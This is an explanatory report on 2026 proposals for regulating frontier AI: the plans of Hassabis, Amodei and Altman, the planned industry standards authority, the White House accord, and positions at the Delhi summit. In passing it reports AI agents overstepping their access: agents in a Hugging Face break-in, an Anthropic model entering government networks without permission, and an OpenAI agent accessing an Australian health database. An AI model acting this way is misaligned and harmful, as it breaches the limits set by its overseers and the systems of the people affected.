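Within about five weeks, the heads of the three leading American laboratories each published a plan for regulating frontier models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Sam Altman of OpenAI, writing in the Financial Times, proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The table is based on the comparison in Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*.

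| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing example | FINRA | FAA | IAEA |
| Type of body | Industry-funded, with federal supervision | Federal agency | US-led international forum |
| Power over models | Voluntary reviews at first, then a compulsory test for the US market | Can block a release from the first day | Certifies countries and companies, and can limit their access to frontier models and markets |

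All three men want someone outside the company to examine frontier models before public release, and they want the United States to lead. They disagree mainly about who should make the final decision. Amodei would give it to the government immediately, while Hassabis would begin with a body that cannot stop a release and strengthen it later.

Amodei's plan deals best with the pressure on Larkfield, because an agency that can block models from its first day doesn't need the companies' goodwill. But Congress would almost certainly have to create the agency, which would have to compete with the laboratories for staff. Hassabis's body could start sooner, but with less authority. Altman's forum has the widest reach in theory, but its leverage depends on other countries needing American models. That leverage was already shrinking in the week of Hassabis's essay, when the Chinese company Moonshot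 released Kimi K3, a cheaper rival to OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

The proposals are compatible. A US body could write the tests, a federal agency could enforce them, and an international forum could persuade other countries to adopt them. Hassabis hoped the American framework would become a starting point for shared international standards.

His plan won unusual praise from competitors. Altman called it "thoughtful", Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussion, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent". Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who generally opposes technology regulation, thought it better than direct government control, according to Kahn. This support shows that the plan was politically plausible, but it is weaker evidence that the plan was strict enough, because the companies that praised it would pay for the body and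 help write its first tests.

### Industry funding

The technology analyst Carmi Levy called the proposal a "self-serving roadmap" for an industry racing ahead regardless of harm. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn about the proposed body's funding in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen was previously chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the US standards institute. They compare the funding with that of credit-rating agencies, which bond issuers paid to rate their bonds. That arrangement damaged public trust in the ratings during the 2008 financial crisis.

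Hassabis partly answered this concern when he told Axios that most of the board should be independent and that its members should include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. At FINRA, public governors must similarly outnumber those from the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations authors reply that a board can change without breaking such a rule, because public members may acquire conflicts of interest of their own. An independent expert could, for example, take consulting work from a laboratory.

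They therefore suggest dividing the work. AI companies should not fund the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", but could fund testing equipment for every evaluator to share, through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons. This would protect the most important decisions while still making the industry pay for the expensive computing. The specifications would need a reliable source of neutral money, probably the taxpayer or philanthropic foundations. A compulsory fee set by law would be another option, since a company could not withhold it after a bad result.

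### The voluntary start

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the International AI Safety Report, accepted the practical case for a voluntary start. But he said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system and called for independent audits of whether companies had met the standards, Kahn reports.

The essay has no such roadmap. Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were "effective and robust", what evidence that would take or by when. A company that disliked the compulsory stage could keep arguing that the tests were not ready, and it would often be partly right, because no test of this kind is perfect.

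However, there is a serious argument for waiting before making the tests compulsory. According to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, the science of assessing frontier models is unsettled. Benchmarks soon become too easy, testers often leave out the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate describes a model at one moment although developers keep changing it. Requiring today's tests by law could hold back safe models and approve dangerous ones. A voluntary period would let testers find these faults before developers had to pass the tests to sell their models.

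Compulsory access is easier to justify than a compulsory pass mark. Each company now decides which models to share and on what terms, usually under a confidentiality agreement. A law could require Larkfield to submit Wren 30 days before release without yet setting the score Wren needs. The testers would then learn from every frontier model, including those from companies with something to hide. A fixed date for reviewing the pass mark would give Bengio much of the roadmap he wants.

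### Models outside the scheme

Kahn points out that a rule about the US market would not stop a government from developing a powerful model for its own military. Such a model could endanger people everywhere even if it were never sold. He adds that if American standards were strict enough, other countries might rely on them, as many medicines regulators rely on the US Food and Drug Administration. That could spread good practice among commercial products, but a military laboratory would have no commercial reason to follow the standards. The comparison also makes the proposed body look better than it should, because the Food and Drug Administration is a public agency. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept standards from an American body that AI companies fund.

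The scheme would also miss models that companies use only internally, such as the research model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in. This gap is larger than the one for military models, because these companies would already be members of the body. A fairly simple remedy in principle would be to require a test before a laboratory gives a new model powerful tools, whether or not it plans to sell the model. This would be harder to enforce than a rule covering only public launches, because outsiders can't see when a laboratory starts using a model internally.

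Early access to every laboratory's models would make the body an obvious target for foreign spies. Its test findings could also be sensitive, for instance if a tester discovered a new way to attack a power grid. The public could not judge the body's work if intelligence agencies controlled all such findings, but if the body avoided dangerous subjects, the United States might first learn about a threat from an adversary. Under Hassabis's proposal, federal agencies and national laboratories would handle the tests that affect national security. This would help but would not settle how much the body could publish.

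### The advantage for established companies

A complex certification process would be much harder for smaller developers than for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already employ the lawyers, security teams and government specialists it requires. Axios reports a fear of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the largest companies from competition. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over "who writes them".

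The exemption for less capable models partly addresses this complaint. A start-up would face no tests until it had built one of the world's best models, and by then it would probably have a lot of money. Hassabis also wanted open-source developers on the board, and thought the title of Frontier Lab would carry prestige.

The exemption does not help a company when it becomes a serious competitor. A 30-day delay might cost Google a little revenue, while a new company with one product could lose its only income for a month. The established laboratories would also have helped design the first tests, so their models might suit those tests better. Gomez has an obvious interest in the matter, as do the companies he accuses, but his question about who writes the rules is a good one. An independent board with its own held-out tests would be a better answer than the exemption.

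### Federal measures before and after the essay

Parts of the plan resembled an existing policy. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), it was a smaller version of a draft he had rejected hours before a planned signing on 21 May, reportedly because Sacks raised concerns.

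The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. They also had to define the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers could voluntarily let the government review such a model during a 30-day window before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to create a licence or permit for AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

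A capability threshold, a 30-day window and a voluntary start were therefore government policy six weeks before Hassabis proposed them. He added an independent body, tests for biology and deception as well as hacking, and a later stage in which models would have to pass the tests. That requirement contradicted the order's promise not to require permits. The government had already complicated that promise by using export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in the same month that Trump signed the order.

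The administration finished its voluntary framework at the start of August but gave no details about its contents, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The most specific public account is a personal blog post by Goryachev (2026), *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, so its details are less certain. Goryachev describes a testing period of up to 30 days, protection for the companies' intellectual property, and security requirements that include measures against dishonest insiders. The threshold is classified, which makes sense for a list of hacking skills but prevents outsiders from checking whether a company should have submitted a particular model.

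Meanwhile, officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were developing a plan closer to Hassabis's proposal, for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. By 17 July the plan had reached the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The SEC was a natural choice because it already supervises FINRA, but its role was unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private companies, and the SEC has no special knowledge of AI safety.

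A draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation then circulated inside the administration and stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support among officials. Li Jia, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of later reporting by The Information, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea, which would have made it harder to win officials over. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further part.

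### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

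According to Li, the companies plan four main tasks for the authority:

- It would support outside testing of models before release.
- It would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would spell out how laboratories should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made.
- It would certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reported that the centre was believed to have lost influence in disputes within the administration.

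The group was considering well-known people for the leading posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, founder of the evaluator METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Such prominent leaders could make the authority more independent than its funding suggests, provided they could publish findings without the companies' permission.

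The most important difference between this plan and Hassabis's essay is enforcement. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law and the SEC back it. The three companies have not described how the authority would enforce its standards, and a private body cannot forbid a company to release a model. It could withdraw a certificate, which would matter if customers or insurers demanded one, but this might have little effect on developers outside the group. Li reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although the standards could cover them later if their models reached the threshold.

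The companies can still do something useful without government help. For example, if they agree on a common form for reporting incidents, other laboratories could learn from a failure like the Hugging Face break-in within days. But Bengio's description of what was missing from the original plan applies even more to the authority, which has a voluntary stage and no stated route to a compulsory one.

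### The White House accord and the position in December

On 29 September, Trump signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies promised technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The agreement has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS points out in *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

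Meta and Nvidia signed the accord although their chief executives had opposed the draft order for a regulator. The accord was presumably easier for them to accept because it lets each company supervise itself. It is broader than the Standards Authority, which only three companies were planning, but weaker because its six signatories have no common standard to meet.

The administration may have become stricter about security incidents in October. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that from 9 October all AI companies had to report such incidents and fix their causes, after an Anthropic model entered government networks without permission. AiSeek is a news-summary site, so this is weak evidence for such a large change, and the article mentions no penalties for companies that don't comply.

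The September accord had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to some. By 31 December 2026 each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

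These deadlines are an improvement because people can check whether a company has met them, but they will probably lead companies to choose auditors before anyone has decided what qualifies a person to audit a frontier model. The Standards Authority is supposed to certify auditors, and the companies appear not to have launched it by early December. The working body Hassabis hoped for by the end of the year was still possible, but federal supervision by then no longer seemed likely.

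By 4 December, members of Congress had taken up the compulsory part of his plan. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills they had put forward that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing, which resembles the network of outside auditors in Hassabis's essay.

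The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is closer to Amodei's plan. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal use and release, so the law would cover a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, those measures would take effect in September 2028, about eight months after the date by which Hassabis thought open models might pose grave biological and nuclear threats.

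## What the summit's speakers meant by global governance

According to a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, many technology leaders and politicians at the Delhi summit called for more global governance of AI. The term covers any arrangement between countries on AI, from regular talks to a body with powers of inspection. The speakers had very different arrangements in mind, and Hassabis, Altman, Amodei and Modi did not use the term in their main speeches.

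### Five degrees of governance

The table sorts the possible arrangements by how much control a country would give up. In the invented example, a company is about to release a model that can find flaws in power station software.

| Degree | What countries agree to do | What happens to the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Meet and exchange views | Ministers discuss such models at their next summit |
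| Shared scientific assessment | Have a joint panel of experts report on the evidence | The panel describes what such models can do, and each government draws its own conclusions |
| Common minimum standards | Put the same basic requirements into their own rules | The company's own government makes it test the model before release |
| A body that inspects | Let outsiders check whether companies and governments comply | Inspectors examine the company's tests and report what they find |
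| A body that can forbid | Accept the decisions of an outside authority | The authority can block the release even if the company's government would allow it |

If countries agree only on standards, a government that wants its own companies to win can enforce them loosely, and other governments may never find out. Inspectors would expose this, but the other governments would still have to decide how to respond. A body that can only inspect is therefore much weaker than one that can impose bans, although people often treat the two as the same.

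The next table gives the strongest arrangement that each of seven speakers asked for during the summit.

| Speaker | Strongest arrangement requested | Whom he wanted to involve |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Minimum standards, suggested tentatively | Countries and companies |
| Altman | An international body, possibly with powers of inspection | The world in general |
| Amodei | Joint testing and exchange of data, without a global body | The Indian government |
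| Guterres | Dialogue and scientific assessment, leading to common safety measures | All UN members, companies, academia and civil society |
| Modi | Global standards for labelling AI-generated content | Countries in general |
| Macron | Rules drawn up with allies | India, European countries and the G7 |
| Lammy | Safety standards of an unspecified kind | International partners and technology companies |

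### Hassabis, Altman and Amodei

Hassabis asked for "minimum standards" in the Bloomberg interview, not on the summit stage. In his keynote, according to Digital Watch's transcript, he asked only for dialogue and cooperation, the weakest form of governance. The day before, he had said that people had to work on AI's technical risks internationally, and that the challenges for society "may actually end up being the harder problem", as Metro Vaartha's *AI to revolutionise science, medicine; societal challenges need global cooperation* reported. He did not say what the minimum standards should require, who should write them or what should happen to a country that ignored them.

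Altman went furthest, telling the summit he expected that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", able to respond quickly when circumstances changed, according to the transcript on Dailymotion. He said that early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that at some point a superintelligence would run a large company better than any executive and do better research than the best scientists. The IAEA is best known for inspecting nuclear facilities, but Altman spoke only of coordination. He did not say who would run the new body or what power it would have over OpenAI. In July he partly addressed this by proposing a forum that could limit countries' and companies' access to frontier models.

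Altman does not seem to have used the phrase "urgent regulation", which the BBC put in quotation marks. He said he was not suggesting that the world could do without "any regulation or safeguards", and added, "We obviously do, urgently, like we have for other powerful technologies." The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation* gives this wording, and the Dailymotion transcript matches it. The BBC's shorter version omits his mention of safeguards, which a company could provide without any new law.

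Altman also warned that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". He preferred to share control, even though some things would then go wrong. His warning does not rule out an international agency, which is neither a company nor a country, but a strong agency would still concentrate power, and he did not explain how to limit that power. He added that people would probably need superintelligence to help them spread the technology's benefits fairly, which would mean that at least some of the rules would come after the technology they were meant to govern.

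Amodei listed three worries in his keynote: the autonomous behaviour of AI models, misuse by individuals and governments, and the loss of jobs. The first two are close to the main threats Hassabis named. But in the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026), he did not ask for a global body to deal with any of them. He wanted Anthropic to work with India on testing models for safety and security, as national AI security institutes already did elsewhere. He also offered to exchange information with the Indian government about AI's effects on employment.

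This is cooperation between Anthropic and one government. It could produce useful evidence, and it could start at once because it needs no treaty. But Anthropic's competitors would not have to join. Amodei's plan later in the year for a federal agency that could block releases was far stricter, but it was only for the United States.

### Guterres, Modi, Macron and Lammy

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, announced in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* that the UN had appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly had created the panel the year before, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was to meet for the first time in Geneva in July. Guterres wanted the dialogue to "advance on common safety measures" so that different countries' rules would work together.

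Such measures would amount to minimum standards, but the dialogue's format suits discussion better than rule-making. The programme in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* invited participants to share their priorities, experiences and "lessons learned". The UN's *Thematic discussion 3* records a session on 7 July, almost three hours long, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In Delhi, Guterres left open who would write the common measures and whether any country would have to follow them.

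When Modi said there was an urgent need for "global standards", he was talking about deepfakes and other fabricated content, as the official English text in PMIndia's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) shows. He wanted labels on AI-generated material, which he compared to nutrition labels on food, and he also called for watermarks and clear rules on showing where content comes from. His phrase sounds close to what Hassabis wanted, but these standards, while helpful against some kinds of fraud, would do nothing to stop an AI agent from breaking into a company.

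Modi also compared AI with nuclear power, which has caused destruction and brought benefits. Altman used a similar comparison to argue for an international agency, but Modi concluded only that people must guide AI in the right direction. At a leaders' session that morning, he called for transparent "glass-box" safety rules, according to a summary by Digital Watch. He presented these rules as an ethical principle, not as a plan for a body to enforce them.

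Emmanuel Macron, the French president, said France was determined "to continue to shape the rules of the game" with allies such as India. According to the rough transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026), he asked for "appropriate rules to prevent abuse" and said France would use its G7 presidency to promote its vision of AI. His most specific request was for India to join France, Greece, Spain and others in protecting children online. France was preparing to ban social networks for children under 15.

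Macron's approach would let willing countries act without waiting for the rest of the world. It works fairly well for protecting children, because each country can restrict services operating within its borders. It would work less well for a dangerous open-weight model, which someone could download from a country outside the group. Macron spent much of his speech on investment and on independence from American and Chinese technology, and he denied that Europe was "blindly focused on regulation".

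David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, told the BBC that technology firms were not the only ones with power over AI safety, that politicians had to work "hand in hand" with them, and that "security and safety must come first". Before the summit he had called for "robust and fair safety standards that protect us all" in the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026). He did not say in either statement who should write the standards or whether they should be the same in every country, so he could have meant common international rules or good national ones.

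### Safety rules or access to AI

Many of the governments in Delhi were more concerned about getting AI than about restricting it. In the second part of the leaders' session, ministers from dozens of countries focused on making sure AI benefited every nation and did not widen the digital divide, according to Digital Watch. Several wanted international cooperation to keep power and wealth from ending up in a few countries. They could reasonably call this global governance, although it has little to do with testing frontier models.

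Modi's speech was mostly about this subject. He wanted AI to be a "Global Common Good" that included people across the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. "India does not see fear in AI," he said. Guterres stressed both subjects, asking for common safety measures and a $3 billion fund to provide developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. He said this was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of companies that take in more than $300 billion a year.

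Lammy put safety first in his interview, but the projects he announced were mainly about access. At a session on 20 February, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026), he promised British support for AI in more than 40 African languages and for a computing cluster at the University of Cape Town. He also launched a research network in Asia, whose work was to include responsible governance. Since 2023, Britain has contributed £58 million to the programme that includes these three projects, roughly a fortieth of the fund Guterres wanted.

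Philip Thigo, Kenya's special technology envoy, made the strongest case for access at Lammy's session. He said that the Global South had never lacked intelligence, only the power to decide how the world recognises and records it. Many of its cultures pass on their knowledge mainly by speech, and he argued that they face an "almost existential" risk if AI models do not include their languages. Thigo was referring to the disappearance of a civilisation, whereas in debates about AI safety an existential risk usually means one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

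At the same session, Ankur Vora of the Gates Foundation said that private companies invest in English and Mandarin because those languages bring in money, and neglect thousands of smaller ones. He therefore wanted governments and charities to pay for language data and tools as public goods. This is a good argument for funding, but it does not involve international rules.

Access and safety can conflict. Modi argued that open code becomes safer because millions of young people can improve it, whereas Hassabis worries that criminals will use open models. A standard that restricted the release of powerful open-weight models would limit the access that many poorer countries want.

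But money for access can also make safety rules more effective. A government cannot check a frontier model without specialists and computers. Julie Delahanty, who heads Canada's International Development Research Centre, said at the session that computing costs far more in African countries than in Germany or Britain. If only a few rich countries can test models, other countries have to rely on those results, even under a treaty that treats its members equally.

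### Hassabis's plan of 2023

Hassabis had been much more specific about institutions in an October 2023 interview with the Guardian. In the remarks quoted by Slashdot, he proposed three stages, starting with a scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Eventually he wanted an equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, to do international research on AI safety. He said there might one day also be an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), "which actually audits these things".

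The plan begins with scientific assessment, moves to a joint laboratory, and ends with inspection. It has no stage for setting common standards, although auditors would need them, and no body that could ban a model.

He thought at the time that existing AI systems posed no such risk, but that the next few generations might, once they had abilities such as planning and memory. The AI agents of 2026 have some of both. By the Delhi summit, however, governments had built only the first stage of his plan, in the form of the International AI Safety Report and the new UN panel.

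Hassabis's July 2026 proposal reversed the order of the 2023 plan. One country would first test models and later require them to pass, and international standards would follow. The new proposal is stricter on companies that sell in the United States than the 2023 plan was, but it requires less of other governments. The most likely reason for the change is political, since by 2025 Hassabis was saying that international agreement had become harder. He may still want the international bodies but no longer expect them to come first.

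### The IPCC, CERN and the IAEA as models

Hassabis said in 2023 that none of these comparisons was "directly applicable" to AI, but that existing institutions offered "valuable lessons".

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. Its volunteer scientists assess published studies rather than doing new research, and governments then approve the summary of each report line by line. This is slow, but a government can hardly dismiss findings that its own delegates accepted. A similar panel on AI could stop countries from arguing about basic facts, such as whether models can already carry out a cyberattack alone.

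The IPCC's full assessments take roughly five to seven years, and by then any AI model in the report would be long out of date. An AI panel has to report much more often, as the International AI Safety Report does. It also has less access to evidence, because the companies that build frontier models hold much of the best evidence about them, while climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission.

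Hassabis also used climate change as a warning, because countries had taken too long to coordinate their response. The Paris climate agreement came in 2015, 27 years after the IPCC was created. Starting with a scientific panel and building up from there could repeat that delay. His plan is easier to defend if countries begin the later stages while the panel is still working.

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to share the cost of particle physics research, and its members now pay for machines that few of them could afford alone. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. A CERN for AI safety could give researchers enough computing power to study large models without depending on a company.

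The comparison fails mainly because particle physicists at CERN have no commercial rivals, whereas several companies already own the most capable AI models. An international AI laboratory would have to persuade these companies to share their models or spend enormous sums training its own, which would make it another competitor in the race. Publishing research openly would also be harder, because a paper on how to get past a model's safeguards could help criminals as well as engineers. The laboratory would need to keep some results secret, and its members might not trust one another to do so.

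The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors examine records, measure the material and install cameras and seals. If a country declared 500 kilograms of plutonium and the inspectors found 492, the agency would demand an explanation, because it treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb.

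Inspectors could not check an AI model in this way. Someone who steals the weights copies them, so nothing goes missing for inspectors to find. Inspectors would do better to monitor large data centres, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a threshold based on large data centres would gradually miss more of the dangerous models.

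The nuclear rules have another weakness as a model for AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges most countries to accept inspections of all their nuclear material, but exempts the five that tested nuclear weapons before 1967. Companies in two of those five, the United States and China, build most of the leading AI models. If countries copied the treaty's structure, they would exempt the governments whose companies they most need to inspect.

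The IAEA cannot forbid a weapons programme either. When it finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. An AI agency with the same powers could warn governments early, but they would still have to act on the warning.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and richer members agree to help them with it. A similar bargain on AI would suit the Delhi summit quite well. Governments could offer poorer countries computing power and training in return for common safety rules. Guterres asked for both money and safety measures, but did not make one a condition of the other.

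### Who was heard at the summit

An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the summit gave multinational companies equal standing with governments, through the leaders' plenary and a round table for chief executives. Charities, campaigners and other civil society groups had no equivalent platform, and neither did labour leaders or human rights defenders.

An afternoon session on 19 February was titled "Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance". According to Digital Watch, it brought the prime minister and senior officials together with the heads of more than two dozen companies to discuss how AI could transform India's economy and society. Sundar Pichai used it to present Google's plans, including a $15 billion AI centre in Visakhapatnam. A government trying to attract an investment that large has some reason to avoid arguing publicly about rules for the investor.

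The critics are right about who had the most prominent places, but civil society also took part. King's College London's *Global spotlight on King's AI expertise at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists civil society organisations among the participants. The head of the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which grew out of a volunteer project that started without funding in 2019, shared a stage with Lammy. But their panel was about languages and access, so she had little opportunity to question what frontier companies should have to do.

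Companies have a good claim to take part, since an inspecting body would need their cooperation or a law to compel it. Any standards would also restrict them, which is a reason to hear from people with other interests at the same level. In his keynote, Hassabis wanted governments, artists, social scientists and philosophers to join the debate. He did not mention trade unions or human rights groups, who are more likely to know when an employer or a welfare office has used AI badly.

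Guterres told the summit that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires". He promised that companies, academics and civil society would have a voice in the UN dialogue in Geneva. This gives campaigners a formal place they lacked at the top level in Delhi, but governments risk little by offering it because the dialogue cannot bind them.

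## The US refusal and what countries agreed

The United States rejected global governance of AI at the Delhi summit and signed the summit's declaration in the same week. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation and said in a speech, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (White House, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He noted that the administration had said this many times, and he had told the UN Security Council much the same in September 2025.

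Kratsios supported some regulation. He said rules to protect the public interest were "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI", and he supported a national law covering children, workers and intellectual property. He wanted "smart updates to existing frameworks", with separate rules for each use and industry. This resembles Hassabis's "smart regulation", since Hassabis also wanted to keep the existing rules for driving and medicine. But Hassabis also wanted extra rules for the most capable models and at least minimum standards between countries, which Kratsios did not ask for.

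### The arguments for refusing

Kratsios argued that central control slows AI adoption. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he said could have brought abundance but was "abandoned and left unrealized" for decades. He also said that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and leaves developing countries behind.

How much a rule slows adoption depends on what it covers. If a few developers have to test their newest models before release, a hospital can still use the models already on sale. Kratsios himself named a lack of trust as one of the two main limits on American adoption, and a serious accident would reduce trust further. Public fear after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power, along with costs and regulation.

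His second argument was that governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people. This is persuasive for schools, welfare offices and child protection, where countries want different things, but much less so for harm that crosses borders. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia has no authority over how an American company tests its agents at home. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council the same day that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI. This is a good reason for countries to cooperate, though not necessarily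 through a central authority.

Kratsios also described international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", but many agreements are neither. In aviation, countries agree on technical standards through a UN agency, and each applies them in its own territory. A government that does not follow a standard has to notify the others. The United States has belonged to this system since the 1940s, giving up some freedom in return for safer flights abroad.

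He also warned that centralisation in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". This is probably his best argument, because an authority that decided who could train powerful models would itself be very powerful. However, the argument does not apply to a scientific panel or a system for sharing incident reports. Power can also become concentrated in one company or government without any international body. Bengio listed concentration of power, catastrophic misuse and loss of control as the three threats he wanted countries to address together.

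### Whether rivals would comply

Opponents of AI agreements often argue that rivals would sign them and then cheat. Kratsios did not make this argument in Delhi, but it matters because Hassabis told the BBC that the West's lead over China might be only months.

Suppose American companies are six months ahead, and an agreement requires every company to test each model for two extra months. If Chinese companies skip the tests, the American lead falls to four months on the next model. It stays at four if the American companies can develop the following model during testing. If they have to finish testing each model before starting the next, the lead disappears after three models.

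The risk that some countries will cheat is a reason to check compliance as well as a reason to stay out of an agreement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed to the Security Council that countries begin with narrow agreements everyone can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to have ways to assess frontier models and verify what others were doing. Compliance would be harder to verify than with nuclear material, so the risk of cheating is a fairly strong argument against strict limits on development. It is a weak argument against sharing warnings about incidents, because a country gains little by withholding a warning and loses little by sharing one.

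### What the United States offered instead

Much of Kratsios's speech promoted American technology. He announced financing help for poorer countries, a programme to include foreign companies in American AI exports, and a branch of the Peace Corps that would send technical volunteers abroad. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the rejection of global governance as part of the same policy, which it calls "real AI sovereignty". In *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Kratsios told NBC News that every country would want to "chart their own AI destiny".

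A government that wants to sell AI abroad has a commercial reason to oppose rules that might delay sales, though its arguments may still be right. Its sales offer also raises a question about how much control buyers would have. Kratsios promised them systems "within your borders, under your control", but four months later a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable two of its models. A country that relied on a model running on the developer's computers could have lost access suddenly, though it would have kept any open-weight American model it had downloaded.

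Kratsios also announced an initiative for "industry-led, open, and secure AI agent standards". If enough countries bought American agents, those standards could become common without a treaty, and other governments would have little say in them.

### The International AI Safety Report

The United States had already declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which appeared shortly before the summit. Bengio, who chaired the report, confirmed this. The United States had supported the first edition a year earlier, and Britain and China backed the 2026 edition.

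Supporting the report would have committed the United States to very little. Bengio and colleagues explain that 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the report's content. A government could therefore support the report without agreeing with it or changing its laws.

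Kratsios's objections to central control don't apply to the report, which has no power to control anyone. His complaint about "speculative risks" is a more likely reason for the US refusal, but a weak one. If American officials thought the risks were exaggerated, they could have used their place on the panel to press for better evidence.

### The Delhi declaration

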